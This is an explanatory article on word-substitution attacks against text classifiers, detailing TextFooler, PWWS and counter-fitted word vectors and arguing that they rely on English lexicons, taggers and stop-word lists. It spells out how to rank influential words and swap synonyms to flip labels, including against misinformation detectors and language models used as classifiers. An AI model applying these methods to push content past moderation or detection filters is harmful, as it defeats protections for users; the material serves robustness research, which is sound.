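# Why word-substitution attacks on text classifiers depend on language-specific resources

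## What a word-substitution attack does and where it needs knowledge of a language

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled. For each new text, it returns a label, usually with a score for every category. A word-substitution attack replaces one or more words of a text with near-synonyms until the classifier returns a different label. The attacker tries to preserve the meaning, so that a human reader would still give the text its original label.

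*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing one word reverses a sentiment classifier's rating. The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text to fill gaps in sentences. It rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the line negative with 100% confidence. "Spotless performance" is slightly odd, but hardly anyone would read it as negative.

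Testers run word-substitution attacks to find out whether a classifier relies on single words. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) argues that a misinformation detector's accuracy does not show how easily someone could reword a malicious text until it passes. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) examined the output of TextFooler, a standard English attack, and found that 49.2% of its successful texts on film reviews and 17.0% on news articles differed from the original by one word. The paper also found that the word "online" repeatedly changed the label of business stories to technology. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) reports that in some applications about thirty words, from a vocabulary of 30,000, accounted for almost half of all label changes.

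Such an error matters little on a film-review site. It matters more to a bank that uses a classifier to stop its chatbot from sending customers anything that sounds like financial advice, or to a platform that filters hate speech. The direction of the error matters too. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, found it easy to make a detector call a real news article fake but much harder to make it call a fake one real, which is the error a propagandist would want.

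### What the attacker can see

In the black-box setting, the attacker can send texts to the target classifier (the model under attack) and read the labels and scores it returns, but cannot see the model's design, parameters or training data. Someone testing a commercial moderation service from outside is in roughly this position. An attacker with full access can find the influential words more directly by using gradients, which show how strongly the score responds to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attacker has to get this information by querying the classifier.

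Some services return only a label, with no score. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works in this stricter setting. It blanks out or replaces random groups of words and counts how often the label stays the same, to find the words that keep it from changing. For the review line "shaping one great character interaction throughline", those words were "great" and "character".

### Five steps

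In the TextAttack toolkit, Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from shared parts: a goal, a way of generating changes, a set of constraints and a search method. A word-substitution attack built from these parts has five steps.

The attacker first splits the text into words: perfect, performance, by, the, actor. In English, spaces and punctuation mark nearly all the word boundaries, but errors still occur. Morris and colleagues mention attacks that mistook a fragment of "aren't" for a whole word and produced "aren'too". Chinese puts no spaces between words, so even this first step requires a program that uses some knowledge of the language.

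Next the attacker ranks the words by their influence on the score. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with what remains. If *F*(*X*) is the score of the current label for text *X*, the importance of a word *w* is

importance(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*).

Suppose deleting "perfect" lowers the positive score from 0.99 to 0.55, and deleting "actor" instead lowers it to 0.97 (these numbers are invented). The words' importance scores are then 0.44 and 0.02, so "perfect" ranks first. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score. Much of the attack's effectiveness comes from this ranking. TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT film-review classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

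Ranking words takes almost no knowledge of English, because a person who could not read the reviews could still delete words and compare scores. The exception is a list of stop words, very common words such as "by" and "the", which attackers leave alone because replacing them tends to break the grammar. All 16 attacks in TextAttack skip them.

Queries to the classifier are no longer enough at the third step, which is to propose candidate words to replace "perfect". Good and bad candidates can't be distinguished by the score alone. "Terrible performance by the actor" would very likely lower the positive score too, but it would change the human reader's label along with the classifier's. Recognizing that "spotless" keeps the meaning and "terrible" reverses it requires knowledge of English.

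Synonyms are words with the same or nearly the same meaning. A word can have several meanings, called senses, and each sense has its own synonyms. "Perfect" means flawless in "a perfect performance" and complete in "a perfect stranger". Even within one sense, the match is approximate. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, doubt that any two words mean exactly the same thing. They give the example of "H2O" and "water", which name the same substance, although "H2O" would look wrong in a hiking guide.

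An attacker can find synonyms in a lexicon, a list of words that records relations between them. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, use WordNet, a hand-built English lexicon. A lexicon lists words under the lemma, or dictionary form. "Sing" is the lemma of "sings", "sang" and "sung", which are its inflected forms. An attacker who wants to replace "sang" has to find its lemma, look up a synonym, and put that synonym into the past tense. English has few inflected forms, but they can still affect a classifier's prediction. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show a BERT classifier reversing its prediction on "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" is changed to "films".

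Word vectors offer another source of candidates. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a program learns it from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In the simplest version the numbers are counts of neighbouring words. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia for how often certain words appear near "pie" and near "computer":

| Word | near "pie" | near "computer" |
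|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3325 |

Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists point in the same direction. Multiply the numbers pairwise, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For "cherry" and "information" this gives

(442 × 5 + 2 × 3325) / (442.0 × 3325.0) ≈ 0.006.

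For "digital" and "information" the result is 1.000 to three decimals, although one word appears near "computer" twice as often as the other, because the formula compares only the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. With a third count added, for "data", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.018 and 0.996. Attackers use the same formula to compare vectors with hundreds of numbers.

However, words that appear in similar contexts are not always synonyms. In one set of vectors, the words closest to "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate". "Terrible" and "perfect" can both come before "performance", so plain vectors may place them close together. TextFooler therefore uses vectors that researchers adjusted with lists of English synonyms and antonyms. Other attacks have a masked language model such as BERT fill the gap in "___ performance by the actor". These attacks have the same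 problem, because "poor" fits the gap as well as "superb".

The fourth step filters the candidates, starting with grammar. A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or grammatical class, such as noun, verb or adjective. TextFooler drops any candidate whose part of speech differs from that of the original word. Morris and colleagues found that this check misses some errors, such as the change from "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

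A candidate can also have the right part of speech but the wrong sense. In another review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". To catch such cases, an attacker can use a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, and reject any new sentence whose cosine similarity to the original is below a threshold. TextFooler uses this check but still accepted the motorbike sentence.

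If the review had read "Perfect performance by Olivier", no dictionary would list a synonym for "Olivier". The attacker could leave the name alone or, as Ren and colleagues do, swap it for another of the same type. A different actor's name changes the facts of the review, but a reader would still call it positive. To make the swap, the attacker needs a named-entity tagger, a program that finds names of people, places and organizations, as well as other proper nouns, and labels their type.

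In the last step, the attacker substitutes each surviving candidate into the text and queries the classifier with each version. If any versions change the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves to the next word in the ranking. The attack on "Perfect performance by the actor" needed one swap. An attack fails if the label hasn't changed by the end of the ranking. Like the ranking, this step relies on queries to the classifier, except for the sentence encoder that picks the closest version.

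Spelling-based attacks, by contrast, misspell influential words so that the model no longer recognizes them. They need no synonyms, but a spell checker can often correct the misspellings.

### New search methods, old word lists

Much recent work has focused on the search, but it has done little to reduce the dependence on English resources. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) use a genetic algorithm that picks words at random instead of ranking them. It keeps a pool of 60 altered versions of a text and recombines those that come closest to changing the label. It applies no grammar or meaning filter, but it still draws its candidates from vectors adjusted for English synonyms and skips words on a standard list of English stop words. The label-only attack of Liang and colleagues uses the same adjusted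 vectors. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares its altered texts on substitute models, but it still has to identify nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and have a synonym set for each.

All of this is easy to download for English. A low-resource language has little digital text, few annotated datasets and few language-processing tools, though it may have millions of speakers. *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) went through TextFooler's requirements one by one and found that most languages have no stop-word list and most low-resource languages have no part-of-speech tagger. Using a large language model to write the altered texts instead does not solve the problem, because such models are known to perform poorly in low-resource languages.

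### Measuring success

Researchers report the outcome of an attack in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that the classifier gets wrong. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right once every successful substitution is in place. Either number follows from the other if the original accuracy is known:

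success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy.

TextFooler cut accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%. In their best case, Singh and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a success rate of 92%, where an older attack had left it at 27.6%. Across their tests, however, their method changed nearly twice as many words as the older attacks did.

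Success rates also depend on how much the attacker can learn by querying the classifier. With 100 queries per text and no access to scores, Liang and colleagues succeeded on 47.5% of film reviews against BERT. Their attack also worked against newer language models used as classifiers, with success rates of 62.2% on Gemma 3, which had no special training for the task, and 32.1% on a small Qwen2.5 model that they had trained for it. Training for the task seems to make a model harder to attack.

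Neither measure shows whether the substitution preserved the meaning. TextFooler once changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and the swap counts as a full success because the label flipped. Removing a filter gives the attacker more candidates to try, so the success rate should, if anything, rise. A high rate in a language with no tagger or sentence encoder may therefore reflect a fragile classifier, or bad substitutions that a filter would have rejected.

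## PWWS: synonyms from WordNet and swaps of named entities

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues, needs fewer resources than TextFooler. It takes synonyms from WordNet and uses a named-entity tagger to find names to swap. The published algorithm has no filter for grammar or meaning, so any word that WordNet lists as a synonym can end up in the altered text.

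### How WordNet is organized

The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. A word belongs to one synset for each of its senses, and each synset covers one part of speech. As *Mapping PPDB to WordNet* describes, WordNet also links synsets to each other, for instance a general term to more specific ones. PWWS uses only the words inside the synsets, not these links.

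"Story" is a useful example because it turns up in the paper's own samples. HyperDic's entry for *story*, from an online dictionary built on WordNet, has six senses, all of them nouns:

| Sense of "story" | Other words in the synset |
|---|---|
| an account of events, in writing, drama or film | narrative, narration, tale |
| a piece of fiction | (none) |
| a level of a building | floor, level, storey |
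| a record of past events | history, account, chronicle |
| a short account of the news | report, news report, account, write up |
| a trivial lie | fib, tale, tarradiddle, taradiddle |

The Open English Wordnet's example sentence for the last sense is "how can I stop my child from telling stories?"

To find candidates for "story", TextAttack pools the members of every synset that contains the word and drops phrases such as "news report", which leaves 13 candidates. The lookup uses only the word, so "a love story" and "the second story of the house" get the same 13. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) also notes that WordNet synonym sets in general take no account of context. WordNet does list the senses separately, but to use them an attacker needs another program to identify which sense a word has in a given sentence. PWWS has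 no such step, and *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that only 20.2% of 26,600 PWWS swaps matched the sense of the original word.

A part-of-speech tagger would narrow the pool somewhat, but the published algorithm doesn't mention one. TextAttack's version of PWWS pools synsets of every part of speech, while the WordNet component of OpenAttack, another toolkit, requires the word's part of speech and looks up only the matching synsets. That would help with a word like "cause", which one reviewer used as short for "because" and which an attack in the paper replaced with the verb "induce". It wouldn't help with "story", since "taradiddle" and "level" are nouns too. OpenAttack also keeps only the first word of any phrase, so "write up" would become "write".

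WordNet lists lemmas, so a substitute can also have the wrong inflection. In another of the paper's samples, a review mentions a film "not based completely on a true story", and the attack replaces "based" with "found". The verb "found" is a fair synonym of "base", but the sentence needs "founded", and "found" reads as the past tense of "find".

Attackers still use WordNet in much the same way. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) picks the words to attack with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. It then draws synonyms from WordNet in a way it calls similar to PWWS. One of its example synonym swaps only changes capitalization, from "Average" to "average".

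### Choosing the substitute and the order

For every word in the text, PWWS measures how much the classifier relies on the word and how much damage the word's best synonym can do. The measure of reliance, word saliency, resembles TextFooler's importance score, except that PWWS marks the word as unknown to the classifier where TextFooler deletes it. With *F*(*X*) again standing for the score of the text's current label,

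*S*(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* with *w* marked unknown).

PWWS then tries every candidate in the word's synonym set, one at a time, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If *w*\* is that best substitute, the drop it causes is

Δ*P*\*(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* with *w*\* in place of *w*).

The final score *H* combines the two measures:

*H*(*w*) = softmax(*S*)(*w*) × Δ*P*\*(*w*).

Softmax turns the words' saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of a word *w* is *e* raised to the power *S*(*w*), divided by the sum of the same expression over every word in the text. PWWS sorts the words by *H* from highest to lowest and replaces them in that order until the label changes. In the published algorithm, it picks all the substitutes before it makes the first swap and doesn't revise them later.

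Take the two-word review "Gripping story", which a classifier rates positive with a score of 0.80. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Saliency | Softmax weight | Best drop | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.30 | 0.562 | 0.20 | 0.112 |
| story | 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.35 | 0.153 |

The classifier relies far more on "gripping" than on "story", but "story" has the higher *H*, so PWWS replaces it first. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.45, the label changes to negative, and the attack stops after one swap.

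Without the softmax, multiplying saliency by drop would have reversed the order, with 0.06 for "gripping" and 0.0175 for "story". The softmax flattens the differences in saliency. Each saliency is the same starting score minus a number between 0 and 1, so two saliencies cannot differ by more than 1, and one word's weight cannot be more than *e* (about 2.72) times another's. The ratio between two words' best drops has no such limit and can easily reach fifty, so in practice the drops will often decide the order.

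In the example, marking "story" as unknown lowers the classifier's probability for the true class by only 0.05, while the best substitute lowers it by 0.35. Most of the larger drop must therefore come from the new word, which the classifier treats as a sign of a negative review. PWWS selects such words, and in an unfiltered pool a strange one like "taradiddle" is as likely to be chosen as "tale".

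Now suppose WordNet had no entry for "story". The synonym set is empty, so the published algorithm skips the word. TextAttack gets the same effect by setting the word's best drop to 0, which makes *H* zero. Replacing "gripping", the only word left, lowers the score to 0.60, so the review stays positive and the attack fails. The classifier is just as easy to fool as before, but the attacker no longer has the word that would fool it. With an incomplete lexicon, a low success rate may just reflect the missing entries.

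Unlike TextFooler, PWWS can't rank the words without a lexicon, because half of its ranking formula depends on the synonyms. Ranking with synonyms also adds queries, since before the first swap PWWS has to query the classifier once for each word and once for each candidate of each word. A 300-word review with five candidates per word would take 1,800 queries.

### Swapping names and numbers

For names, Ren and colleagues add one more candidate to the synonym set. Suppose a negative film review mentions a place. The attacker runs a named-entity tagger over a collection of labelled reviews to list all the places in it, removes every place that occurs in a negative review, and picks the most frequent one left. The same procedure gives one replacement for names of people, one for names of organizations, and so on.

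Named-entity taggers commonly label numbers too, and all the named-entity swaps in the paper's film-review samples are numbers. For negative reviews the replacement was always 7, which Ren and colleagues describe as the most frequent number in positive reviews. Their rule, as stated, would exclude 7 if even one negative review contained it. One of their negative samples rates the photography "7 or 8 out of 10", so they can hardly have applied the rule strictly.

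Some of these swaps don't affect the label. In a review that mentions "three attempts to get through this movie", PWWS changes "three" to "7", which if anything makes the review harsher. Other swaps damage the text. One reviewer complains that a tame horror film received an 18 certificate in Britain, and PWWS changes the 18 to a 7, so the complaint no longer makes sense. The same reviewer introduces "the 3 tales in summary" and lists three, but PWWS changes this number to 7 as well, so it no longer matches the list.

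The rule is also flawed in principle, because it deliberately picks an entity that is typical of other classes. In film reviews, 7 is probably common in positive texts because people give good films seven out of ten, so putting it into a negative review can add real evidence that the review is positive. The risk is greater in news, where a name often indicates what an article is about. If an attacker replaces a company in a business story with an organization that appears only in sports stories, a reader may well doubt the label too.

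Besides WordNet, the swap needs a named-entity tagger for the language and a set of texts labelled with the classifier's categories. The labelled texts are a demanding requirement for an attacker who is supposed to have only query access. TextAttack omits the entity swap from its version of PWWS because, according to its documentation, the swap requires the full dataset and the true labels in advance. The toolkit's version keeps the WordNet lookup and the scoring formula, and its only restrictions are that it may not change a word twice or change stop words. "PWWS" can therefore refer to either the original attack, which needs a tagger, or TextAttack's version, which does not.

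The original version can also replace words in names with WordNet synonyms, because it adds the new entity to the synonym set without removing the ordinary synonyms. In a long sample from Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted into ten topics, "My Little Pony" becomes "My Little Jigger", since a pony and a jigger are both small measures of spirits. "Electronic Arts", the games company, becomes "Electronic Graphics", and a "car boot sale" becomes a "railroad rush sale". The label changed from business to games, but the classifier's confidence was 10.04% before the attack and 10.01% after it, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten topics.

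### What gets through

Ren and colleagues ran five attacks on one negative film review. All five used WordNet, but they differed in how they chose which words to replace and what to replace them with. The review complained that the film dragged on "over a small love story". The attack that picked synonyms at random changed this to "a belittled honey taradiddle". Another attack, which worked through the text in order and chose the most damaging synonym each time, produced "a humble passion level". "Sleep" became "quietus", an old word for death, and "please don't watch this movie" became "please don't learn this pic".

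PWWS reversed the label of the same review with a single swap, replacing the 10 in "i gave this movie 1/10!" with a 7. One out of seven is still a terrible rating, and the rest of the review is as hostile as before. However, the paper prints the change as "1/10 (7)", so the 7 may have replaced the whole fraction, in which case the film's new rating of 7 contradicts the rest of the review. This is a much cleaner result than the other four, but not because of the lexicon. The PWWS candidate set also included "taradiddle" and "level", and the attack succeeded before it reached them.

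In other samples PWWS did use WordNet, with mixed results. In a headline about South Korea, it replaced "nuclear shock" with "atomic shock", a change few readers would notice, and the classifier's label changed from science to world news. But it also turned the "police chief" targeted by a scam into a "police headman", and the "volatility" of biotech shares into "excitability".

Choosing the right sense would have prevented the excitable shares, but it wouldn't have prevented every change in meaning. The first film review in the paper's list of successes called a movie "funny as hell", and PWWS changed it to "laughable as hell". A lexicon can reasonably list the two words together because both can describe something that makes people laugh, but "laughable" is usually an insult. The classifier switched from positive to negative with 75% confidence, and a human who read only that sentence might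 have done the same.

### The results in 2019

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on three datasets: IMDB film reviews, the Yahoo! questions and AG's News, whose articles fall into four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The classifiers were small neural networks of types that were common before BERT. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, looks for informative short sequences, while an LSTM reads a text in order and carries information forward. These are the accuracies before and after the attack, with the share of words that PWWS replaced:

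| Dataset | Classifier | Before | After | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | word-based CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| IMDB | two-directional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| AG's News | character-based CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 18.93% |
| AG's News | word-based CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers | word-based CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 25.43% |

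PWWS succeeded on about 94% of the film reviews that the word-based CNN had classified correctly. It replaced 3.81% of the words, which is about 12 words in a review of average length. On news the success rate was only 37%, although PWWS replaced more than four times the share of words. An article about a football match probably contains many words that point to sports, so replacing a few with synonyms still leaves others that indicate the topic.

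Since the competing attacks also used WordNet, comparing them with PWWS separates the effect of synonym choice from the effect of replacement order. Against the word-based CNN on IMDB, random synonyms reduced accuracy to 45.36%. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word and replacing words in reading order reduced it to 10.00%. Switching to the PWWS order reduced accuracy to 5.50% and the share of replaced words from 15.06% to 3.81%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from testing synonyms for the most damaging one, while the ordering mainly reduced the number of words replaced.

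Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether people could still read the altered texts correctly. For each of three classifiers, the workers labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified each text.

| Texts | Classifier accuracy | Human accuracy | Suspicion score |
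|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN: original | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| IMDB, CNN: altered | 22.0% | 93.0% | 2.50 |
| IMDB, LSTM: original | 86.0% | 93.0% | 1.70 |
| IMDB, LSTM: altered | 12.0% | 88.0% | 2.08 |
| AG's News: original | 81.0% | 63.9% | 2.62 |
| AG's News: altered | 69.0% | 58.0% | 2.89 |

For film reviews, this is decent evidence that the sentiment survived, since human accuracy fell by five points while the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than seventy. It is weaker evidence that the substitutes were synonyms, because nobody asked the workers whether the meaning had changed, and a reader can get the sentiment of a 300-word review right with a dozen strange words in it. The news figures don't show much. The workers had trouble with the four categories even in the original articles, and the classifier still got 69% of the altered ones right, so most of the altered articles the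 workers read came from failed attacks.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, later tested the PWWS ranking against BERT, with added filters for part of speech and meaning. On Yelp reviews, with candidates from WordNet, attacks using the ranking succeeded 58.2% of the time. Replacing words in random order succeeded 53.9% of the time and took less than a third of the queries. A simpler greedy search, which tries every swap and makes the best one each time, beat the PWWS ranking by 2.5% on average and needed fewer queries in 8 of 15 comparisons. Yoo and colleagues question whether the ranking is worth using.

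The source of the candidate words mattered much more than the order in which words were replaced. With the PWWS ranking held fixed, the success rate against BERT on Yelp was 58.2% with WordNet, 95.1% with HowNet (a lexicon that covers Chinese and English), and 35.3% with the synonym-adjusted word vectors that TextFooler uses. The filters for meaning were not the same in all three cases, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the word source alone. Order mattered more with HowNet, where replacing words in random order reached only 72.3%, but that 23-point gap is still much smaller than the 60-point gap between the best and worst sources.

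## TextFooler: adjusted word vectors, a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder

TextFooler takes the words whose vectors are closest to the original word's vector, then discards those that fail a check on part of speech or sentence meaning. It does not use a lexicon, unlike PWWS, which could replace only names and numbers without WordNet's entries. TextFooler's method works only if words with close vectors are synonyms, but in ordinary word vectors they are often opposites.

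### Why ordinary word vectors make a poor thesaurus

A program learns word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in nearly the same contexts. A window can face east or west, and a restaurant can be expensive or inexpensive, without much change in the surrounding words. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, listed the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a freely available set of English vectors, before and after an adjustment they call counter-fitting:

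| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

An attacker who used the unadjusted vectors as a thesaurus could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive". If the label changed, the attack would count as a success even though the text now meant the opposite. The adjusted neighbours are far better, but they are not all synonyms. The neighbours of "expensive" include the verb "afford", and those of "British" include "BBC", which could replace it in few sentences without changing the meaning.

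Mrkšić and colleagues were working on dialogue systems for restaurants and tourist information, not on attacks. They wanted these systems to recognize "pricey" as another word for "expensive" without also accepting "cheaper".

### How counter-fitting moves the vectors

Counter-fitting starts from finished word vectors, a list of synonym pairs and a list of antonym pairs. It measures the distance between two words as

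*d*(*u*, *w*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *w*),

so two vectors that point the same way have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1. A cost function adds up everything that is wrong with the current positions, and a program moves the vectors in small steps to lower the cost. The function has three terms. In the formulas, a prime (′) marks an adjusted vector.

The antonym term pushes opposites apart:

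AR = Σ max(0, δ − *d*(*u*′, *w*′)), summed over all antonym pairs, with δ = 1.

A pair of antonyms stops adding to the cost once its vectors are at right angles or further apart. The synonym term pulls synonyms together:

SA = Σ max(0, *d*(*u*′, *w*′) − γ), summed over all synonym pairs, with γ = 0.

With γ at 0, synonyms add to the cost until their vectors point in exactly the same direction. The preservation term protects what the vectors had already learned from text:

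VSP = Σ max(0, *d*(*u*′, *w*′) − *d*(*u*, *w*)), summed over every word *u* and each of its original neighbours *w*.

Neighbours here are words within a distance of 0.2 in the original vectors. The term adds to the cost when two such words drift apart, so a word that appears on neither list tends to follow its neighbours. The total cost is a weighted sum,

*C* = *k*₁AR + *k*₂SA + *k*₃VSP,

and Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. The whole adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

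Suppose that in the original vectors "superb" and "dreadful" have a cosine of 0.8, while "superb" and "splendid" have a cosine of 0.6 (all the numbers in this example are invented). An attacker who accepts every neighbour with a cosine above 0.7 would take "dreadful" and reject "splendid". The distances are 0.2 and 0.4, so the antonym pair adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the cost and the synonym pair adds 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. The program can lower the first penalty only by moving "superb" and "dreadful" apart, and the second only by bringing "superb" and "splendid" together. After some steps the numbers might look like this:

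| Pair | Cosine before | Penalty before | Cosine after | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, dreadful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| superb, splendid | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The same threshold of 0.7 now keeps "splendid" and rejects "dreadful".

### The word lists behind the vectors

The formulas need the two lists of pairs, which Mrkšić and colleagues took from two English resources. The first was the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a very large collection of English words and phrases with similar meanings. Its second version also labels how the members of a pair are related. They treated pairs labelled as equivalent as synonyms and pairs labelled as mutually exclusive as antonyms. They took only antonyms from the second resource, WordNet, counting two words as antonyms if any sense of one was the opposite of any sense of the other.

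This gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles. The synonym pairs could cover at most 63,656 words, so at least 12,771 had no listed synonym. Any adjustment to their vectors had to come from the antonym list or from the movement of neighbouring vectors.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of English word pairs that many people had rated for similarity of meaning alone. The score is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the vectors ranked the pairs as the people did. Individual raters reached 0.78 on average. Besides GloVe, they tested Paragram, a set of vectors that another group had already trained on PPDB.

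| Lists used in the adjustment | GloVe | Paragram |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| PPDB antonyms | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| PPDB synonyms | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| WordNet antonyms | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| all three | 0.58 | 0.74 |

For Paragram, the whole gain came from the WordNet antonyms. PPDB added nothing, presumably because training had already built its information into the vectors. GloVe gained from each list, and most from the WordNet antonyms.

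Five of the eight serious errors that counter-fitting fixed in Paragram involved pairs on neither list, such as "happiness" and "luck", which had been too close. But "groom" and "bride" stayed too close, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". SimLex-999 also measures something slightly different from what an attacker needs. For example, counter-fitting moved "cat" and "lion" closer together, which matches the human ratings even though the words are not synonyms.

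TextFooler uses these vectors, which Jin and colleagues chose for their SimLex-999 score. Morris and colleagues, in their rebuilt version, identify them as counter-fitted Paragram. The attack therefore depends on PPDB twice, once to train Paragram and once to adjust it, and on WordNet for the antonyms. This dependence is easy to miss because others did the dictionary work in 2016 and put the resulting vectors online. An attacker working in a language without such lists could still train ordinary vectors on text, but those vectors would place words like "east" and "west" close together.

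TextFooler uses WordNet only for antonym pairs, as a list of words to keep apart. Its synonyms come from PPDB and from the contexts in which words occur. The literature can give the impression that TextFooler looks up synonyms in WordNet, as PWWS does. For example, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) write in *OASIS* that many attacks build on WordNet and HowNet, and in the next sentence they name TextFooler together with PWWS.

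PWWS has no candidates for a word missing from WordNet, so it leaves the word unchanged. TextFooler still finds neighbours for a word missing from both of the counter-fitting lists, but they may include the word's opposite. Sparse resources would therefore lower PWWS's success rate, but they could leave TextFooler's high while making its substitutions worse.

### An earlier attack on adjusted vectors

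Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had already built an attack that used counter-fitted GloVe vectors. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions. It then tries each of the word's eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the sentence. A language model that Google had trained on a billion words of English ranks these substitutes by how well they fit the context. The attack keeps the best four and uses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

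A genetic algorithm combines such swaps. It starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one swap. To make a new version, it picks two existing ones, favoring those closest to the wrong label, takes each word at random from one or the other, and adds another swap. It runs for up to 20 rounds and changes at most 20% of a review's words.

In one example, a negative review contained the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "kids" to "youngsters", and "considered" to "regarded". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%. A human reader would still read the review as negative, though "the one part I regarded slightly funny" is no longer good English.

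On film reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against an LSTM classifier and changed 14.7% of the words. Making the same kind of swap greedily, without the genetic algorithm, succeeded 52% of the time. Twenty volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label in 92.3% of their answers. They rated the difference between the altered and original reviews at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference as small.

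The success rate also depended on the language model. Morris and colleagues tested a faster version of the attack with a stricter fluency check, and it succeeded on 73.0% of film reviews against their own LSTM. They had expected a lower rate because of the stricter check.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler replaces the genetic algorithm with a ranking of the words, and the language model with a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder.

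The ranking rests on the importance score introduced earlier. If deleting a word changes the label from *Y* to *Z*, that score also includes the rise in the new label's score:

importance(*w*) = [*F*ᵧ(*X*) − *F*ᵧ(*X* without *w*)] + [*F*_Z(*X* without *w*) − *F*_Z(*X*)].

Here *F*ᵧ and *F*_Z are the scores of the two labels. Suppose that deleting "perfect" cuts the positive score from 0.99 to 0.30 and so raises the negative score from 0.01 to 0.70 (invented numbers again). The importance is then 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38. The added part can change the order of the words only when there are three or more labels. With two, a word whose deletion changes the label always causes a larger drop than one whose deletion does not, so it would rank higher anyway.

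TextFooler skips stop words, using lists from NLTK and spaCy, two text-processing toolkits. The lists include "the", "when" and "none". Skipping a word like "none" protects the meaning of the sentence as well as its grammar.

TextFooler takes the highest-ranked remaining word and computes the cosine between that word's vector and the vector of every other word in the vocabulary. It keeps up to 50 words with a cosine above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose these values by trial to balance variety and similarity. A lower threshold lets in more candidates, including more words with a different meaning.

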